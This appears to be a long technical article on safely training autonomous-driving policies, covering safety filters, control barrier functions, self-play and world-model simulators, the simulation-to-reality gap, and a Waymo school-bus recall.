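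During training, a supervisor program predicted the car's next state and looked it up in this table. If the state was missing, the supervisor steered the car towards the centre of the track instead. The policy started from random settings, with no practice in simulation, and its only reward was −1 each time the supervisor stepped in. The car drove at a constant 2 metres a second and paused after every 20 steps to update its policy. It never crashed, and after two laps (about 800 steps and 10 minutes) it could drive without the supervisor.

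Evans and colleagues compared this policy with one trained for 30,000 steps in a simulator, where it could crash and restart. Both policies then drove the real car unsupervised on the training track and a second track.

| Measure on the real car | Trained in simulation | Trained on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time, training track | 35.5 s | 32.5 s |
| Average steering angle, training track | 0.22 rad | 0.06 rad |
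| Lap time, second track | 12.8 s | 10.1 s |
| Average steering angle, second track | 0.31 rad | 0.09 rad |

The policy trained on the car was faster and weaved much less, but real experience may not be the reason. The two learners had different rewards, and the supervised one also steered more smoothly when both drove in simulation. Its average angle on the training track there was 0.03 radians, compared with 0.30 for the other learner. The supervisor's penalty may therefore account for much of the improvement.

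The method also scales badly. Even with a fixed speed and no traffic, the table holds 65,600 states for each square metre of track. Twenty possible speeds would raise that to 1.3 million, and each variable describing another vehicle would multiply it again. One way around this is to train a network to approximate the boundary of the safe region, as Dallas and colleagues did. In one of their tests, a human driver steered too little in a bend of an oval track, and their filter kept the car on the road. When they simulated the same bend using only the driver's commands, the car ran off the outer edge.

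### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A *control barrier function* replaces the table with a formula. The designer chooses a number h that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the limit. The filter then allows an action only if h keeps a set share of its value over the next step:

h(next) ≥ ρ × h(now), with ρ between 0 and 1.

If h starts above zero, this condition keeps it there.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 20 metres behind a stopped car. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so its braking distance is 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres. If h is the gap minus the braking distance and a 2-metre margin, then h = 20 − 10 − 2 = 8. With ρ = 0.8, h must be at least 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 after the next 0.1-second step.

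| Action | New gap | New braking distance | New h | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 4 m/s² | 18.98 m | 10.82 m | 6.16 | blocked |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 18.99 m | 10.40 m | 6.59 | allowed |
| Hold speed | 19.00 m | 10.00 m | 7.00 | allowed |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 19.03 m | 9.03 m | 8.00 | allowed |

A projecting filter would cut the blocked command from 4 to about 2.9 metres per second squared, the largest acceleration that passes. The limit tightens as the gap shrinks. At the same speed and a gap of 12.5 metres, h is 0.5 and the car has to brake at about 4.5 metres per second squared. Full braking always passes in this example, because the gap and the braking distance then shrink by the same amount.

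That last property depends on the choice of h. Suppose the designer ignores braking distance and sets h to the gap minus 2 metres. At 10 metres a second and a gap of 7 metres, h is 5. Holding speed for one step reduces h to 4, exactly the 80% required, so the filter allows it. At the next step h must be at least 3.2, but even full braking reduces it to about 3.0, so no action passes. By then, more than a quarter of a second has passed since the car could last have stopped in time.

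Xu and colleagues found that barrier filters often have no valid action in dense traffic. These filters usually check one step ahead, but acceleration changes the gap between cars only gradually, by changing their speed. In the simulations, five types of one-step filter had no valid action in 18% to 59% of steps, and every collision that occurred with these filters in use followed such a step.

### Keeping a way out

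A *predictive filter* looks further ahead by always holding a complete backup plan. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes the procedure:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter searches for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the proposal, respects every limit, and ends in a *safe terminal set*. This is a set of states in which a known controller can keep the car safe, such as standing still out of the traffic.
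3. The car carries out only the first action, and the filter plans again from the new state.
4. If the filter finds no new plan, the car follows the rest of the old one, which still ends in the safe set.

According to the review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), the plan may also end in a safe state that the machine has visited before. For a car on the ramp, the plan has to be long enough to reach the safe state. A car travelling at 25 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared takes about 3.1 seconds to stop, which requires 32 planning steps at ten steps per second.

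Some filters save computing time by fixing the backup manoeuvre in advance, usually as a stop. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three such designs and identifies a shared weakness: they judge the policy's action only by whether the backup would keep the car safe. If a car could easily swerve around an obstacle but not stop in time, a filter whose only backup is braking will block the approach.

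Xu and colleagues combined a barrier function with a braking plan. Their barrier function, h, is the smallest clearance the vehicles would have if they all braked to a standstill along their routes. They tested the method on ten deliberately reckless policies, which drove 16 simulated vehicles on a roundabout or 12 at an intersection. In the table, the certified set contains the states from which the braking plan avoids all contact. A fallback means that the system switched to the braking plan because no milder correction passed the check.

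| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that left the certified set | Fallbacks per 1,000 vehicle-steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – |
| One-step barrier, exact vehicle shapes | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – |
| Best one-step barrier from earlier work | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – |
| Earlier barrier with a backup plan | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 |
| Switch straight to braking | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 |
| Xu and colleagues' barrier | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 |

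All three filters with a backup plan prevented every collision, which supports the case for looking further ahead. However, the earlier barrier with a backup plan lost its guarantee in 14 runs and avoided collisions in those runs by luck. Traffic also flowed better because vehicles reached their exits instead of crashing. With Xu and colleagues' filter, 1.20 vehicles per second completed their routes, compared with 0.87 without a filter.

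### Can a policy learn behind a filter?

One objection to filtering is that the policy is never trained on the consequences of its errors. Suppose the policy steers towards a wall, the filter steers away, and the car collects its usual reward. If the learning program records that reward under the policy's original command, the policy isn't penalised for steering at walls. It may then drive well only while the filter is running.

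Wang trained policies on 70% of 3,000 highway scenes taken from drone recordings of German traffic, and tested them on the rest.

| Training | Collisions, filter on | Collisions, filter off | Reached goal, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 3.07% | 83% |
| Filter | 0% | 29.27% | 48% |
| Filter, with a penalty for each correction | 0% | 4.33% | 90% |

The filtered learner had no accidents in training, but without its filter it crashed more than nine times as often as a policy that had learned from crashes. Penalizing the learner more for larger corrections removed most of the difference.

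The size of the penalty matters too. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) varied it for a small drone that had to follow a figure of eight within limits on position, speed and tilt. The highest possible return was 250.

| Weight of the correction penalty | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
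| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a weak penalty, the drone could barely follow the path without the filter. With a penalty weight of 10, it followed the path equally well with the filter on or off, but scored about 3 points below the best filtered result. Like every other policy in the experiment, it still broke some of the limits when the filter was off. A policy with a good return therefore still needs the filter, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise leaving it on.

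Adding a filter only after training can reduce performance. In the simulated drone experiments, policies trained with neither a filter nor a penalty scored 222.1 alone and 200.2 with the filter. Such a policy can keep choosing actions that would break a limit while the filter keeps correcting them, which makes the motion jerky. During training, these policies broke a limit in 83% of steps, compared with 0.2% for policies trained with the filter. Filtering made each training step about five times slower in this simulator, but the drones trained with it needed far fewer steps.

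A filter that blocks too much could also stop the learner from ever finding the best behaviour. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering during training does not lower the performance a learner eventually reaches if the filter is permissive enough. In its tests, filtered learners matched or beat unconstrained ones. Making a car's filter permissive enough is hard. If the designer guesses too cautiously and the filter blocks every three-second gap, the car will never collect evidence that some of those gaps are safe.

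Xu and colleagues continued training their reckless driving policies with the filter on, adding a penalty whenever it corrected an action. No vehicle crashed during training. Afterwards, with the filter off, the policies had 0.04 collisions per kilometre, down from 0.89. When the same training used a standard penalty for low time to collision and no filter, the policies had 2.29 collisions per kilometre during training and 0.59 afterwards.

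### Predicting the next correction

A penalty indicates that an action was wrong but not what to do instead. *Beyond Safe Execution* introduced SOAR-Flow in October 2026, a method whose policy learns from the filter's corrections. The filter combines a barrier function with a predictive plan, and the policy starts by imitating 24 drives by a human.

SOAR-Flow credits each reward to the action the vehicle carried out, so the policy gets no credit for proposing a dangerous action that the filter then corrected. When the filter changes an action, training pulls the policy's output in that state towards the corrected action. Otherwise, the policy learns from reward as usual.

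The method also trains a second network to predict future corrections, an idea it takes from HACO's use of human takeovers. The network estimates

P = (1 − γ)(i₀ + γi₁ + γ²i₂ + …),

where each i is 1 if the filter corrects that step and 0 if it does not. P is 0 for a drive without corrections and 1 if the filter corrects every step. Training favours actions with a low P, so the policy can learn to slow down or move over early, before a correction becomes necessary. As the predicted corrections become rarer, the program reduces the weight of both lessons and leaves the policy freer to pursue reward. The filter itself stays as strict as before.

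In simulation, the filter corrected 0.72% of the trained policy's actions. It corrected 1.98% without the prediction network and 4.98% when the policy did not learn from corrected actions, so both parts reduce the need for correction.

The real-world tests used an uncrewed ground vehicle, which trained on two obstacle courses. In one, an obstacle blocked a side on which the human had shown the vehicle how to pass. In the other, the vehicle had to weave around two obstacles in a figure of eight. A third course, a right-angled bend with two obstacles, was used only in the final test. Each success rate comes from 20 trials with the filter off, though an ordinary tracking controller still turned the policy's target points into steering and speed.

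| Measure | Imitation only | After SOAR-Flow | The filter's own controller, no learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections, blocked side | 4.31% | 0.68% | – |
| Safe success, blocked side | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Safe success, figure of eight | 65% | 100% | 95% |
| Safe success, unseen bend | 55% | 95% | 85% |

At ten decisions a second, the drop in corrections means one corrected decision every 15 seconds on average instead of one every 2.3. The success rates are less certain. If two equally reliable policies had three failures between them in 40 trials, all three would belong to the same policy nearly a quarter of the time, so the difference between 100% and 85% is weak evidence by itself. As with the 20 clean merges on the ramp, 20 successes in a row are still consistent with a true failure rate of 14%. The improvement on the unseen bend, from 11 successes to 19, is much harder to explain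 by chance.

The trained policy also completed the figure of eight faster than the controller without learning (15.4 seconds compared with 16.7) and kept slightly further from the obstacles, so it had learned to do more than copy its corrector.

### Correcting only where recovery is possible

A correction can avoid a collision and still leave the car in a situation that its policy handles badly. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) addresses this by defining two sets of states for a given policy. The *feasible set* contains the states from which the policy would drive safely forever. The *recoverable set* contains the states outside the feasible set from which some other sequence of actions would bring the car safely back into it.

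One example is a motorway with a slip road. The original policy can only keep to the centre of the main lane, so its feasible set is a strip around that centre. A car that has drifted a little to one side is recoverable. Some cars on the slip road are not recoverable because they cannot reach the strip without a crash, even though a different policy could keep them safe where they are.

Guan and Li leave the original policy π unchanged and add a correction δ behind a gate g:

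edited action = π(s) + g(s) × δ(s).

The gate is 0 in the feasible set, so the car drives there exactly as before. It switches to 1 when the car enters the recoverable set and back to 0 when the car returns. The correction is trained to maximise β^T, where T is the number of steps until a safe return and β is slightly below 1. A quicker return therefore scores higher, and a crash scores 0.

In one simulated scene from the nuPlan recordings, a car slowed for a red light while another vehicle edged out from the side. The original policy kept braking, and the vehicles collided. The edited policy accelerated in three short bursts, none longer than a second, and got past the other vehicle. When Guan and Li removed either of the first two bursts, the collision happened again.

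They then tested the edited policy in simulation on 1,708 scenarios from the nuPlan dataset. For comparison, they retrained the whole network on the same training scenes with ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Unsafe scenarios repaired | Safe scenarios made unsafe | Unsafe scenarios in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 244 |
| Edited | 117 | 13 | 140 |
| Retrained as a whole | 111 | 593 | 726 |

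The published figure of 48% fewer safety incidents comes from 117 repairs among 244 unsafe scenarios. Including the 13 new failures lowers the reduction to 43%. Retraining the whole network repaired nearly as many scenarios but made 593 safe ones unsafe, which is a strong reason to limit where a correction applies. Scenarios counted as unsafe only if the car collided or left the drivable area, so a repair that broke a traffic rule would still count as a success.

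Guan and Li prove that the edited car stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in the feasible or the recoverable set. The proof uses the exact sets, but in practice two neural networks estimate them from simulated drives of limited length. With these estimates, more than half of the unsafe scenarios stayed unsafe.

### What the guarantees assume

Every filter predicts the future with a model of the vehicle, so its guarantee is only as good as that model. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, explain that engineers represent the model's error either as a disturbance with a known maximum or as a probability distribution. *Beyond Safe Execution* shows what a known maximum does to a barrier. If the real h can fall short of the required value by up to ε at each step, then after t steps

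h(t) ≥ ρᵗ × h(0) − ε × (1 − ρᵗ)/(1 − ρ).

For the car behind the stopped vehicle, with h = 8 and ρ = 0.8, the guaranteed minimum changes as follows.

| Error per step | After 0.5 s | After 1 s | After 2 s | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.62 m | 0.86 m | 0.09 m | 0 |
| 0.1 m | 2.29 m | 0.41 m | −0.40 m | −0.5 m |
| 0.5 m | 0.94 m | −1.37 m | −2.38 m | −2.5 m |

The loss tends towards five times the error per step, so the 2-metre margin in h can absorb an error of up to 0.4 metres a step. If the model treats a pedestrian walking towards the car at 1 metre a second as stationary, the error could be 0.1 metres a step. The same mistake with a cyclist approaching at 5 metres a second could produce an error of 0.5 metres, which is more than the margin can absorb. Raising ρ to 0.95 makes the car slow down earlier, but the possible loss grows to 20 times the error. This is because,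 once h is negative, the rule requires the car to recover only 5% of the shortfall at each step, so errors can build up faster than the car corrects them.

An error in the braking figure makes h itself wrong. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared instead of 5, its braking distance from 10 metres a second is 12.5 metres. The filter still calculates 10 metres and lets the car get as close as 12 metres to the stopped vehicle at that speed. If the car brakes from there, it hits the vehicle at 2 metres a second.

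The maximum error is an estimate. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how far their real drone strayed from its model and found a largest error of 0.127. Many of the measurements were outliers, so they gave the filter a bound of 0.052, the mean plus three standard deviations. The filter worked well in their flights, but the strict guarantee no longer applied. In *Beyond Safe Execution*, the ground vehicle using the controller without learning hit an obstacle on the unseen bend even though the controller's predictions satisfied the barrier condition, so at least one assumption failed.

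A small mismatch can also leave a predictive filter with no valid plan. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) add a second calculation that always has a solution, because it penalizes exceeding the limits rather than forbidding it. This calculation steers the system back to states where the original filter works. They demonstrated it in numerical examples.

Filters also rely on the car's perception being correct. Evans and colleagues' supervisor used a map of the track walls and an estimate of the car's position. A person who stepped onto the track would not have been on the map, and the supervisor would have let the car drive into them. A filter likewise cannot protect people the sensors miss. Most of these guarantees also hold only at the moment of each check. At 25 metres a second, a car checked every 0.1 seconds travels 2.5 metres between checks.

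The assumptions about other people are the hardest to verify. A filter that allowed for anything they might do would never let the car leave the ramp, since any driver could swerve at any moment. Wang therefore assumes that others mostly obey the law. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* criticises methods with guarantees for relying on idealised models that fit the randomness of real traffic poorly.

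Xu and colleagues assume that every vehicle runs the same filter and broadcasts its position and route without delay, and that no pedestrians or cyclists are present. When they replaced 1,264 recorded human drivers on a German roundabout with such vehicles, the median journey became 14% shorter and there were no collisions. Much of the gain came from entering smaller gaps. Human drivers had an even chance of pulling out when the next car on the roundabout was 3.9 seconds away. For the filtered vehicles, that gap was 1.4 seconds. The filter has no right-of-way rule, and in one case a car already on the roundabout had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 metres a second to let another in. This was safe because the braking car ran the same filter, but a human driver who expected to have priority might not have braked in time.

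## What can be learned in simulation, and what only on the road?

No safety filter catches every error, so most developers first let a policy make its mistakes in simulation. A simulated crash does no damage, and engineers can repeat a rare event thousands of times with small changes. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a driving simulator built at Apple that covers 7.2 million km an hour on one computer with eight graphics processors, for less than $5 per million km. At that rate, a simulated fleet could drive the 272 million death-free miles needed to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers in about 61 hours, for under $2,200. But the result would be evidence about real roads only if the simulated cars, surfaces and people behaved like real ones.

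### Four kinds of simulator

Engineers program the roads, vehicle physics and traffic behaviour in a hand-built simulator such as CARLA. The road users follow simple rules and scripts, which causes crashes that no driver could prevent. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their policy in CARLA, 20% of the infractions involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road and did not react when the car tried to avoid them. Another 33% came from gridlocks among CARLA's own vehicles. Rendering camera images also takes time. *Pictura* (2026) contrasts image-rendering simulators with abstract ones, which compute millions of steps a second but give the policy only positions, speeds and points on the road.

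A replay simulator moves other road users along paths recorded in real traffic, so their movements are realistic, but they can't react to the learner. If the learner brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recorded car behind may drive into it. Some replay simulators also reconstruct the sensor data. In a test where nothing reacted to the car, *RealEngine* (2025) found a gap of only about 1% between the scores of plans based on real sensor data and those based on its reconstructions.

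Self-play puts copies of the learner in the other vehicles. The copies react to the learner and improve as it does, so traffic gets harder to handle without anyone designing harder scenarios. However, the copies may settle on driving habits that no human shares.

A world model is a neural network that generates the next sensor readings from the previous ones and the car's action. It can produce scenes that nobody recorded or programmed, but a scene that looks convincing can still show a car sliding too far or not far enough on snow.

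### 1.6 billion kilometres among copies

GIGAFLOW uses self-play in 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users on a variant of one of eight synthetic maps. A single network with six million parameters controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. The network receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users but not their goals.

Each road user receives rewards for reaching its goal and keeping to its lane, and penalties for collisions, running red lights and harsh movements. The program sets the weights of these terms at random and gives each road user only its own. Some drivers are therefore cautious, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The policy can't identify which kind of driver it is facing, so it has to learn to cope with all of them.

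The program discards up to 80% of the steps because they barely change the policy, and keeps those in which an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected. A full training run takes just under ten days and covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving.

In one simulated test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After about 3 million km of training, cars in the furthest lane sometimes managed to merge. After 90 million km, all of them did so reliably. No company could let a system that is still learning to merge drive that far in real traffic.

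Without further training, the policy beat the best specialised programs on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks, the last of which uses Waymo's recordings. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged it at fault in only five. In nearly all the others, a simulated vehicle caused the crash or the scenario began with two road users already overlapping.

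In a separate test, the policy drove more than 3 million km between incidents, compared with about 829,000 km between police-reported crashes for US drivers. This comparison favours the policy because human drivers encounter drunk and distracted people, whereas the policy met only copies of itself that the team had set to prioritise safety. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also point out that all their work took place in simulation and largely left out perception. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) begins to address perception with policies that learn from simulated images and then adapt to real ones.

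### Habits that people do not share

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed GIGAFLOW's design to train a driving policy on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use the policy. Its failures show what self-play can leave unlearned, but not how GIGAFLOW itself would drive in Tartu, because their networks were a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and trained on far less driving.

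The policy lost points for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line spanned only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team reviewed, the car drove around the line through the oncoming lane. When a pedestrian was walking over a crosswalk, the car stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and passed in front in 15%.

The team also staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. None of the cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the line from the policy changed the outcome only once. Two copies of the policy can manage without the give-way rule because they decide who goes first in the same way, but a human driver on the main road would expect to have priority.

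One remedy is to add a little human driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a network to imitate a small set of recorded drives. They then trained a second policy by self-play, with a penalty for differing from the imitator. The penalty is a weight multiplied by

D = Σ p_human(a) × ln(p_human(a) / p_car(a)),

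where the sum covers all possible actions a, and the two p's are the probabilities that the imitator and the policy give to each action. Suppose the imitator waits at a narrow gap 90% of the time and goes 10% of the time. If the policy waits 80% of the time, D is 0.04. If it waits only 10% of the time, D is 1.76. The policy can still depart from human habits, but only where the reward makes up for the penalty.

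The team tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes, first among copies and then among replayed human drivers.

| Training | Human driving data | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions among replayed humans | Left the road among replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with imitator | 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with imitator | 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
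| Imitation with fine-tuning | 52 days | 6.1% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Training with half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. But the car left the road more often, so the share of drives that succeeded hardly changed, at 96.8% compared with 96.7%. This may still be an improvement, because hitting another road user is usually worse than leaving the road. The humans in the test were replayed recordings that could not react, so the test doesn't measure how people would respond to either policy.

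### Making rare dangers common

Almost nothing dangerous happens in ordinary simulated traffic, a drawback it shares with ordinary driving. Feng, Sun and colleagues addressed this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023) by training the surrounding vehicles to drive normally most of the time but make a dangerous move, such as cutting in, at selected moments.

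This makes crashes far too common, so the method corrects for it with *importance sampling*:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ P/q, summed over the tests that end in a crash.

Here n is the number of tests, P is the probability of a test's events in normal traffic, and q is their probability in the staged traffic. Suppose a cut-in happens once in 100,000 normal drives, but the program stages it in one test out of ten. Each resulting crash counts as 0.00001/0.1, or one ten-thousandth of a crash. If 1,000 tests produce 20 such crashes, the estimated rate is 2 per million drives. Ordinary testing would need about 10 million drives to record 20 crashes.

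The surrounding vehicles had to learn when to attack, but useful moments were too rare for ordinary reinforcement learning to succeed. Dense learning deletes every state in which no crash is close and joins the remaining ones. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the steps, and the attackers learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning with all the data made no progress.

On a simulated two-lane road, the car crashed in about one staged test in 310, compared with one in 6.3 million in normal traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 staged tests, compared with 190 million in normal traffic, and the two estimates agreed. However, the staged estimate is only as good as its model of normal traffic. The method also misses any danger that the program never stages, and Feng and colleagues left out weather. They used dense learning to train only the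 attackers and left training the tested car on these events to later work.

### Rebuilding an accident

*ADAPS* (Li, Wolinski and Lin, 2019) is an early example of learning from a specific crash. Its policy drives in a three-dimensional simulator, using images from a front camera, until it has an accident. The program then copies the accident into a simpler two-dimensional simulator, where a collision-avoidance algorithm looks for ways to avoid it. The program identifies when the algorithm first detects the conflict, when it could last have avoided the accident, and when the impact occurs.

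The algorithm then computes many safe paths around the obstacle. The program places the car at points along these paths in the first simulator and records the camera image and correct steering angle at each one, so one crash yields many examples of what the car should have done. It also labels situations as safe or dangerous to train a separate network that decides when the car needs to take evasive action.

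The accidents in ADAPS were simulated, so the program had the position of every object. After a real accident, engineers have to work from sensor records, which may be incomplete, and guess how other people would have responded if the car had acted differently.

World models make it easier to explore such alternatives. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a system based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos to generate interactive scenes. Waymo trained it further to produce laser-scanner readings as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's actions or the positions and behaviour of other road users, and they can change the weather or time of day with a written request. The system can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would record.

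One of Waymo's examples begins with a real encounter with a wrong-way vehicle and continues with generated images. Waymo also uses the model to test whether its car could safely have gone ahead when it gave way. Methods that reconstruct a scene from recordings produce flawed images when the new route differs too much from the original, because no camera saw the missing parts. Waymo reports that its model stays realistic in such cases, although quality is harder to maintain in long simulations.

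Waymo's other examples include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant, but the company gives no error figures. For the question about giving way, the important figure would be how often the generated drivers respond as real ones do, because a realistic image of an oncoming car does not show whether its driver would have slowed down.

### How large is the gap?

A faulty simulator can create false confidence by hiding failures that occur in reality, or false alarms by producing failures that do not, according to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026).

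Both occurred in an experiment by Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025). *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* tested the same two driving systems on a small indoor car and in a simulated copy of its surroundings. One system was a neural network trained on real drives to steer from camera images. The other detected obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them. The experiment also included two combinations of real and simulated testing. In *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, the real car moved but received only simulated sensor data. In *mixed reality*, it received real sensor data with virtual objects added. The table gives the number of failed runs, in which the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

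| System and course | Reality | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

On an easier course, neither system failed in any setting, so a team that tested only there would have found no gap.

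The depth sensor runs failed because of perception errors. When the team gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation. The simulated car also travelled 30% too far for the same throttle, and its left-turn radius was 45% too small, but these errors mattered less than perception. That may not be true for a full-size car, because the test car averaged only about 0.6 metres a second in the throttle tests and was never close to losing grip.

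Vehicle physics matters more at speed. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that one policy succeeded in 99% of simulated runs but in 8 of 10 real ones. If the true success rate were still 99%, 8 or fewer successes in 10 runs would occur less than 1% of the time. The paper also reports a simulated speed of 9.8 metres a second on an outdoor trail and real speeds of 3.0 to 3.8, but cautions that these come from different policies and so don't measure the gap between simulation and reality.

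A common remedy is *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulated physics so that the policy can't rely on one exact vehicle. The Tartu team varied how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration by up to 10% either way, without telling the policy. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress when the team moved them to CARLA. The team also varied the friction coefficient from 0.7 to 1.3. Across that range, the highest possible speed on a bend with a 20-metre radius rises from 11.7 to 16 metres a second. But the range leaves out snow and ice, which Tartu's roads have in winter.

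Researchers have studied the behaviour of other road users much less than perception. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 15 dealt only with this behaviour and 84 only with perception. The indoor car and the bicycle robot met no other traffic, so neither experiment measures this part of the gap.

The indirect evidence is discouraging. Policies trained by self-play alone collided in 1.0% of scenes when driving among copies of themselves and in 2.7% among replayed human drivers, including collisions that were not their fault. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* that policies drove worse when the researchers removed other vehicles from a simulated scene, although the task should have become easier. The policies had apparently learned to use nearby cars as cues even when those cars didn't matter. In near-collisions,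 their internal predictions picked out the dangerous vehicle too late. Such a policy may do well in familiar simulated traffic but fail when real traffic looks different.

### What a closed track adds

A closed track has real tyres, brakes, sensors and delays but no members of the public. *MILER* (2026) tested a simulation-trained policy on two different real vehicles. The developers removed the mechanism that transfers the policy to a real vehicle and let the policy issue control commands directly. The vehicle then failed at the first curve, headed towards an obstacle and stopped in front of it, a fault that could have injured someone on a public road.

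Engineers can also use track results to correct the simulator. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared a racing car's recorded laps at Monza with simulated laps driven by the same software. Monza's slopes and banking are slight, but adding them to the simulation brought it closer to the recordings.

A track is also useful for choosing between policies, because the best one in simulation may not be the best on a real vehicle. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) calls this a performance flip and traces such gaps to physics, sensing and computing delays. A team should test several policies on the track, because it can't discover a flip by testing only the one that did best in simulation.

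Virtual traffic lets a real car practise dangerous encounters without the risk of hitting another vehicle. Feng and colleagues tested a full-size Lincoln on real tracks, surrounding it with simulated cars trained to drive adversarially. They needed about 156 tests on a motorway track and 117 on an urban track to estimate its crash rates to within 30%, instead of more than 20 million on each. The Lincoln's steering and braking were real, but the other drivers were simulated, so the estimate will be wrong if real drivers cut in at different moments or respond differently when the car brakes.

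### Which errors need real traffic?

Driving software can learn to avoid an error entirely in simulation if engineers know exactly what the correct behaviour is and can check it from positions and rules. Examples include turning from the wrong lane, clipping the kerb with a rear wheel and driving around a red light through the oncoming lane. A second simulator with different scoring can catch errors that the first one misses. The Tartu team found the red-light error in CARLA, which counted it as a violation when their own simulator did not.

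Engineers need a real vehicle to find errors of grip, timing and sensing, but they can find most of them away from public roads. They can wet a track, place a dark object on it at night or delay a brake command. This works only for conditions that somebody thought to test. Engineers could easily recreate on a track the heavy smoke that caused trouble for Zoox at emergency scenes, once they knew about the problem.

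Errors that depend on how people respond to the car appear only in traffic. In simulation, a car on a slip road can learn to reach traffic speed before it merges, and track tests can show how well it accelerates on a wet surface. Neither can show whether the driver behind will make room for a driverless car, close the gap to keep it out, or brake in surprise. Recordings made before driverless cars arrived can't include these reactions, which may also change as people get used to the cars.

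## How do commercial fleets learn from their mistakes?

A company that runs thousands of driverless cars will see reactions that no simulator predicted, but nobody sits in the cars to take over when they drive badly, so the company needs another way to notice errors and remove them from every car. It first detects the event and decides how serious it is (triage). It then reconstructs the event, usually in simulation, and changes the software by retraining it or adding a rule. Regression tests check that the change has not broken behaviour that was correct before. The company releases the new version to a few cars before the rest and watches for the error to return.

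### One error, from release to recall

In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis began driving past stopped school buses. Drivers in Texas and Georgia must wait while a school bus shows flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, traces the fault to software released on August 20.

Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses, and it had caused no such trouble. The August release made this feature dangerous by changing a different part of the system, which predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, so the car drove on.

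| Stage | What Waymo reported | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | On September 22, field monitoring picked up a car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on | How monitoring selects events, and how many it found |
| Triage | In October, engineers analysed a rise in such events; on October 30, a safety committee ordered a fix outside the normal release schedule | The rate of events, and the rate that triggers action |
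| Reconstruction | Engineers identified the conflict between waiting for the bus and getting out of its way | Whether they replayed the events in simulation |
| Change | Waiting for the bus now takes priority | Whether this was a new rule or retraining |
| Regression tests | "Successful validation" | The tests, the number of bus encounters and the pass mark |
| Staged release | All affected cars received the update between November 5 and 17 | Error rates with and without the update during those days |
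| Monitoring | No collisions, and 12 traffic citations between September 25 and November 14 | How often cars passed buses after the update |

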